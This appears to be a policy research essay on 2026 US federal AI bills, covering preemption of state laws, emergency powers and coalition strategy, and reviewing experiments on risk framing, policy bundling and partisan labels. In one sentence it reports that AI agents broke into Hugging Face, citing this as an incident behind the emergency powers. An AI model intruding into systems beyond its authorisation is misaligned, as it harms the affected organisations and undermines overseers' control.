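The coalition can most plausibly claim credit for the changes made between June and July. Trahan's office attributes the narrower preemption and the sharper audits to seven weeks of feedback. A statement on the bill's introduction, archived by Capitol Releases, also credits researchers and civil society advocates. Politicians often thank critics whose support they want, but the changes do match the complaints. For example, the bill spared child safety and consumer laws, which Haworth and Steinhauser had said were at risk.

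The origin of the emergency powers is less clear. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that month, and one sponsor cited the incident when introducing the bill. However, the section on emergency orders fills more than 15 pages and has its own hearings, deadlines and court appeals, so staff had probably begun writing it before the break-in. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model had already led the White House to consider reviewing models before their release.

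The incidents probably contributed more to the stronger powers that followed. Schiff wrote about rogue agents and experts' warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and Jacobs and Beyer gave similar reasons for the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the incidents do not explain why preemption disappeared. The Senate draft came after most of them and still would have overridden state laws, although it also would have let the government block unsafe models.

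The elections explain that better. Trahan's bill is the clearest comparison, because she kept the clause in July and removed it in November. By then her party was about to take control of both houses, and its leading members on AI had rejected the clause. She also lost the formal support of Obernolte, her main Republican partner, because of the change. Beyer, Jacobs and Cantwell had taken their positions before the elections, which gave Democrats the power to act on an opinion they already held.

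The coalition had helped to spread that opinion. Jacobs described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", which is close to Haworth's complaint in June and the demand in the September letter. But the phrase is common in American debates over federal and state power, and Democrats, who had opposed the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously, would probably have resisted preemption without any help from AI safety groups. Maloy said the bill left room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. She had her own reason to want this, since the White House had pressed Utah to drop HB 286 nine months earlier.

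Holding out for a better deal has therefore led to better proposals, and the state laws it protected are still in force, but it has not produced a federal law. Leicht concedes in the essay that a united coalition has a respectable argument, which is that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and cannot win elections against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. The November results strengthened that argument. But a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and, in practice, the signature of a president who has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. Adam Thierer, who proposed the original moratorium, said in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry was still asking for a single national rulebook at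 the end of November.

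## What experiments and polls show about attention, packages and party

The AI bills of 2024 to 2026 each passed or failed for several reasons, so the effect of breadth is hard to isolate. Experiments, which can change one thing at a time, have tested whether alarm about one AI danger reduces concern about another, whether adding subjects to a climate plan wins or loses voters, and how much a political label matters. Most of the work on packages and labels concerns climate policy, which has divided Americans by party for much longer than AI has.

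### Does one danger crowd out another?

The largest experiments on attention tested AI ethics advocates' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

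Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

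Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. This table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing:

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
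| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

With this many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After a correction for that, only the two rises in the first row and the rise of 0.18 remain significant. So the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing ordinary harm too.

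The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people in the third experiment and found a small rise instead. Judging by the figures they report, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

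AI safety advocates have the opposite worry, that attention to bias, jobs and children will displace attention to catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this too, by comparing the existential risk ratings of people who read about immediate harms with those of people who read nothing. Their article gives no effect size for that comparison, but their data are public, so anyone could calculate it.

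The effect may not be the same in both directions. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms and that AI was less capable of causing them, and people may drop a weak concern more easily than a strong one.

A survey of 82 people did test both directions. Respondents who thought about AI bias first were no less concerned about AI safety afterwards, whether asked about its importance, policy or research funding. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other. Comparing the two question orders is the right test of the advocates' worry, but the sample was tiny. If half the respondents took the questions in each order, the survey would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for a change in question order.

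Both studies also let participants express high concern about every risk. A participant can rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The results therefore count against the idea that hearing about one danger makes people indifferent to another, but that idea is only a small part of the claim about effort.

A campaign may depend more on whether people rank catastrophic risk high enough to act on it. It came last in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll of public concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors work for Seismic, attributes the weak response to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to connect extinction with their own lives. The paper recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships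 and poor mental health, and reports that a test of messages with 1,063 people supported this approach.

Campaigners ran this study to test their own approach, but its result agrees with the British trial in which extinction was the least mobilising harm. It doesn't show something that matters to AI safety advocates, which is whether a parent who joins a campaign because of a message about chatbots and mental health will go on to support safety tests for frontier models or will want only an age limit.

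### Climate plans with extra parts

In the summer of 2019, political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested whether Americans would support climate policy more if it came with social and economic reforms. They used two conjoint experiments, which randomly vary the parts of a proposal to estimate how much each part changes support for the whole. Their 2,476 respondents judged plans built from a set of 40 policies.

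According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Common Dreams (2020), adding economic measures such as guaranteed jobs or retraining for fossil fuel workers to a climate-only plan raised support by an average of 12 percentage points. Adding social measures such as affordable housing or a $15 minimum wage raised it by 11. The additions worked particularly well among people of colour, according to the abstract, which Auburn University reproduced to advertise a talk by Bergquist.

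Democrats liked the economic additions more than Republicans did, but those additions did not reduce Republican support for the plan. Two social additions, free college and universal, government-run health insurance, did reduce it, even though they made the plan more popular overall. A package can therefore gain voters while becoming more partisan, and a coalition's total support won't show the partisan shift.

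In a second survey, of 1,049 Americans in May 2020, the same team started with a popular measure, emergency spending on the pandemic, and added the climate policy to it. Adding investment in wind and solar power raised support by 8.5 points and did not reduce it among Republicans. Frontier rules in a child safety bill would similarly be a second subject in a bill that voters already want. The comparison is limited because clean energy was itself popular and familiar, while few voters have ever thought about reporting safety incidents at AI companies.

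A later study, *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), found no gain in support from bundling. It surveyed 2,521 American adults in August and September 2021, half of them liberals and half conservatives. One group rated four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. Four other groups rated the same policies, each paired with something else. Answers ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support) in steps of a third.

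| What the researchers added | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.27 |
| Social justice, such as a quarter of infrastructure contracts for firms owned by women or racial minorities | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on the rich or a public health insurance option | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
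| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Only the falls of 0.05 and 0.08 in average support are statistically significant. Average support would fall by 0.05 if about one person in seven moved down one step on the scale, for example from slight support to slight opposition.

The social justice measures reduced support among conservatives and didn't increase it among liberals, who mostly supported the climate policies already. The pause on regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but their support didn't change. The gap between the two sides narrowed only because liberals' support fell by about 0.12. Marshall and colleagues suggest that voters weigh a clause they dislike more heavily than one they like.

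Both teams found that economic additions did not put conservatives or Republicans off, but one study found a 12-point gain in support from them and the other found none. The studies tested different policies, and Bergquist's team used plans with many parts while Marshall's used simple pairs. The pandemic and a change of president also came between the main surveys. A sensible reading is that popular additions sometimes help and divisive ones carry a real risk of harm.

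If the same holds for AI, which subjects a package adds matters much more than how many. Rules on algorithmic bias resemble the social justice measures, which conservatives disliked even when no party was named. Child safety and protection from higher electricity bills are closer to roads and bridges. Preemption resembles the pause on environmental regulations, because its supporters offer it as a concession to people who distrust new rules. In the climate experiment, that pause reduced support more than anything on the left's list. But sponsors of AI bills usually offer preemption to win over companies and senators, and a survey of voters can't show whether those groups would respond better.

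### From popularity to passage

Marshall and Matthew Burgess had earlier compared 418 climate bills that American states enacted between 2015 and 2020 with 450 that failed, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Common Ground*. Two thirds of the enacted bills passed in Democratic-controlled legislatures and one third in Republican-led states.

About a third of the bills passed with sponsors from both parties. The Bren School's *Researchers shed light on opportunities for bipartisan cooperation* reports that bills with Republican or bipartisan sponsors nearly always passed by wide margins, while those with only Democratic sponsors passed narrowly. It seems Democrats would vote for climate bills from either party, but Republicans preferred their own.

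Republican legislators tended to support climate bills that helped poor people, but tended not to support ones that used academic language about social justice or treated people differently by race. In *Advancing Bipartisan Decarbonization Policies*, an undergraduate thesis based on an earlier, smaller set of the bills, Marshall (2021) found that bills without an explicit environmental justice component were more likely to pass and to have sponsors from both parties. This correlation may not be causal, because sponsors who added justice provisions may also have written stricter bills or introduced them to make a point.

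Restrictions on consumers or businesses passed less often than incentives and were less likely to have bipartisan sponsors. This is a disadvantage for frontier AI rules in any form, because almost all of them are restrictions or duties. The pattern is consistent with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, whose sponsors kept them narrow and still had to give up their strongest requirements.

One reason a plan can do well in a survey and badly in a legislature is that politicians often misjudge what voters want. Bergquist (2019), in *Voter Attitudes and Climate Policy*, a talk for legislators, cited research showing that representatives underestimate public support for climate policy and that this mismatch carries over into their votes. The representatives were not simply following the voters of their own party.

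Respondents also judge a plan before companies have bought advertisements against it or opponents have singled out the clause most likely to cause alarm. Surveys count each person's support equally, while a single committee chairman can stop a bill that most people mildly favour. None of the climate surveys measured whether respondents would still support a package after its climate rules were removed, so the results don't show how often a clause survives bargaining. In the invented example of a package with a 50% chance of passing, the surveys help estimate the 50% but not *s*, the chance that the frontier rules are still in it.

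Research on lobbying comes closer to the bargaining itself. Early studies found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, or did worse. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) offers an explanation, based on 122 coalitions and 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Coalitions with more varied members got what they wanted more often than less varied ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less often on issues that attracted little.

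Junk argues that partners with little in common find it harder to coordinate and risk their reputations by working together. When an issue is crowded, policymakers fear the consequences of a decision without wide support, so they value a sign that unlike interests agree. The partners also have more reason to settle their differences. When few people care about an issue, the difficulties remain but most of the benefit disappears.

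In 2024, when the Romney group's bill expired without a hearing, catastrophic risk probably still got little attention in Congress. By September 2026 it was getting much more, with AI companies, unions, children's groups and several senators all pressing their own versions of the issue. Junk's evidence suggests that a broad coalition should have become more useful over that period. But Junk measured whether coalitions achieved a preference they shared, so the result is weak evidence about partners who each want a different clause.

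American evidence supports this. When a federal agency plans a new rule, it publishes a draft and invites comments. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 such drafts from 2005 to 2015 and found that agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with many kinds of organisation. They did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. An alliance of unions, researchers and consumer groups might therefore do well with officials filling in the details of a frontier AI law, even without Republican members, but the study does not show that such an alliance could get the law through Congress.

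### How a label becomes partisan

The Green New Deal, a 2019 resolution by Democrats in Congress, combined climate policy with jobs, labour rights and education. It shows how quickly a popular package can become one party's cause. In December 2018, when the idea was still little known, 81% of registered voters supported it, as did 57% of conservative Republicans, according to surveys cited in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022). By April 2019, 59% of voters had heard of it and Republican support had fallen dramatically.

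McConnell then tested the effect of the name "Green New Deal" in an early 2021 survey of 1,203 people in rural parts of eleven western states. Respondents gave their views on a package of climate and other policies, but only some of them were shown the name. The name reduced support by 9.1 percentage points. Adding information about how climate change would affect respondents' own region did not restore the lost support.

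About a third of the residents were Democrats, and fewer than 1% of those contacted took part, so the effect may differ nationally. Even so, the 9.1-point effect is about three quarters of the 12-point gain that Bergquist's team found from adding economic policies.

Other experiments on the Green New Deal varied who endorsed its policies and how much the policies would cost. Telling voters the cost made little difference, but endorsements mattered a good deal. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to support policies that members of their own party backed. McConnell also cites studies in which people reacted more strongly against the other party's endorsement than in favour of their own party's.

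These results are the best support for the worry about partisan coding. They also suggest that a name or a prominent sponsor can do the same harm as the contents of a package. A frontier-only bill that became famous as a Democratic leader's project would be at risk too. Blackburn took the opposite risk when she named her draft the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which might please Republican voters but gives Democrats a reason to dislike it before reading it.

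Polls from 2023 and 2025 suggest that voters have not yet divided over AI in this way. In May 2023, five months before Biden signed his executive order, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 70% of Trump's 2020 voters thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

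The polls asked different questions, so these figures do not show a trend. But they make it unlikely that Biden's order, which included sections on equity, turned most Republican voters against AI safety rules. Gallup asked its question only months after Trump revoked the order.

Pew did find a partisan gap in whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In 2025, 54% of Republicans did, but only 36% of Democrats. People usually trust the government more when their own party runs it, and Trump had just returned to office. The gap would matter for a bill that gave a federal regulator strong powers, because the opposition party might like those powers but distrust the people using them.

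Politicians disagree more than their voters do, though not always along party lines. Trump, Cruz and Johnson resisted binding rules, while Hawley, Blackburn, Utah's governor and many other Republican officials wanted either binding rules or the freedom for states to make them. The most expensive fight over frontier regulation in the 2026 campaign was the Democratic primary between Bores and Lasher, who had both sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Leicht, congressional leaders preferred members to avoid the subject.

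If voters had pushed the parties apart, candidates would probably run on the difference. The president's position, the industry's money and the dispute over state laws better explain the politicians' behaviour. A split among politicians can still spread to voters later, because people take cues from leaders they trust. Most Republicans who supported the Green New Deal in December 2018 had probably never heard a Republican attack it, and voters' agreement about AI rules may be equally shallow.

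The same mechanism could also help AI safety advocates. When Trump had the companies sign his accord in September 2026, he gave Republican voters a signal that the danger was real. Researchers could show people the same frontier rule under Trump's name, a Democrat's name or no name, and add bias or child safety provisions for some participants. This would separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the package, and so test the claim about parties far more directly than climate research can.

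### Lawmakers' time

Most bills in Congress die in committee, so the bills that committees choose to consider are the best measure of what lawmakers make time for. Across more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, committees were more likely to consider those whose supporters came from a wide range of industries and causes. Bills backed by large coalitions of similar groups had no such advantage, and neither did bills backed by groups that gave a lot of money to campaigns. A likely reason is that chairmen don't want to waste a hearing on a bill that will fail later, and support from very different groups suggests that it won't.

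The pattern was stronger for bills from the majority party and when different parties held Congress and the presidency. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and Trump is still president, so both conditions will apply to Democratic frontier AI bills from January 2027. This evidence supports a broad coalition behind a narrow bill, as AI safety advocates had for SB 53, at least as much as it supports a package. Groups may also prefer to endorse bills they already expect to advance, which would make their support partly a result of a bill's good prospects.

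Even these data can't show what a committee neglected while it was considering something else, and the claim about effort is mainly about that neglect. Suppose a coalition persuades a chairman to hold a hearing on chatbots and children. The chairman may then feel that the committee has dealt with AI for the year, or may have learned enough to take up frontier models next. Counting which bills got a hearing can't distinguish these two effects, because it doesn't show what the chairman would have done without the hearing on chatbots.

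The same limit applies to the other side's complaint about distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential agendas for AI governance can make documented harms less visible, which could happen even if the public's concerns never changed.

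*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes a simulation in which congressional staff in Washington responded to lobbying on health policy. Its theory is that busy staff judge a coalition by its credibility much more than by its arguments. If that is right, a respected children's charity could win a hearing for a frontier AI rule when an unknown AI safety group could not, even if the charity's staff knew little about frontier models. Researchers could run a similar simulation on AI policy, giving staff a fixed number of hearings to allocate and varying whether the same coalition asked for frontier rules alone or for child safety rules as well.

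Without such a test, the events of 2026 can be explained in more than one way. The House passed its children's package in June, while the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. Work on child safety may have taken time and goodwill that frontier rules needed. But the House had been working on children's online safety for years before it saw the FRONTIER Act, and its leaders were in no hurry to regulate AI companies, so they might have left the bill in committee anyway.
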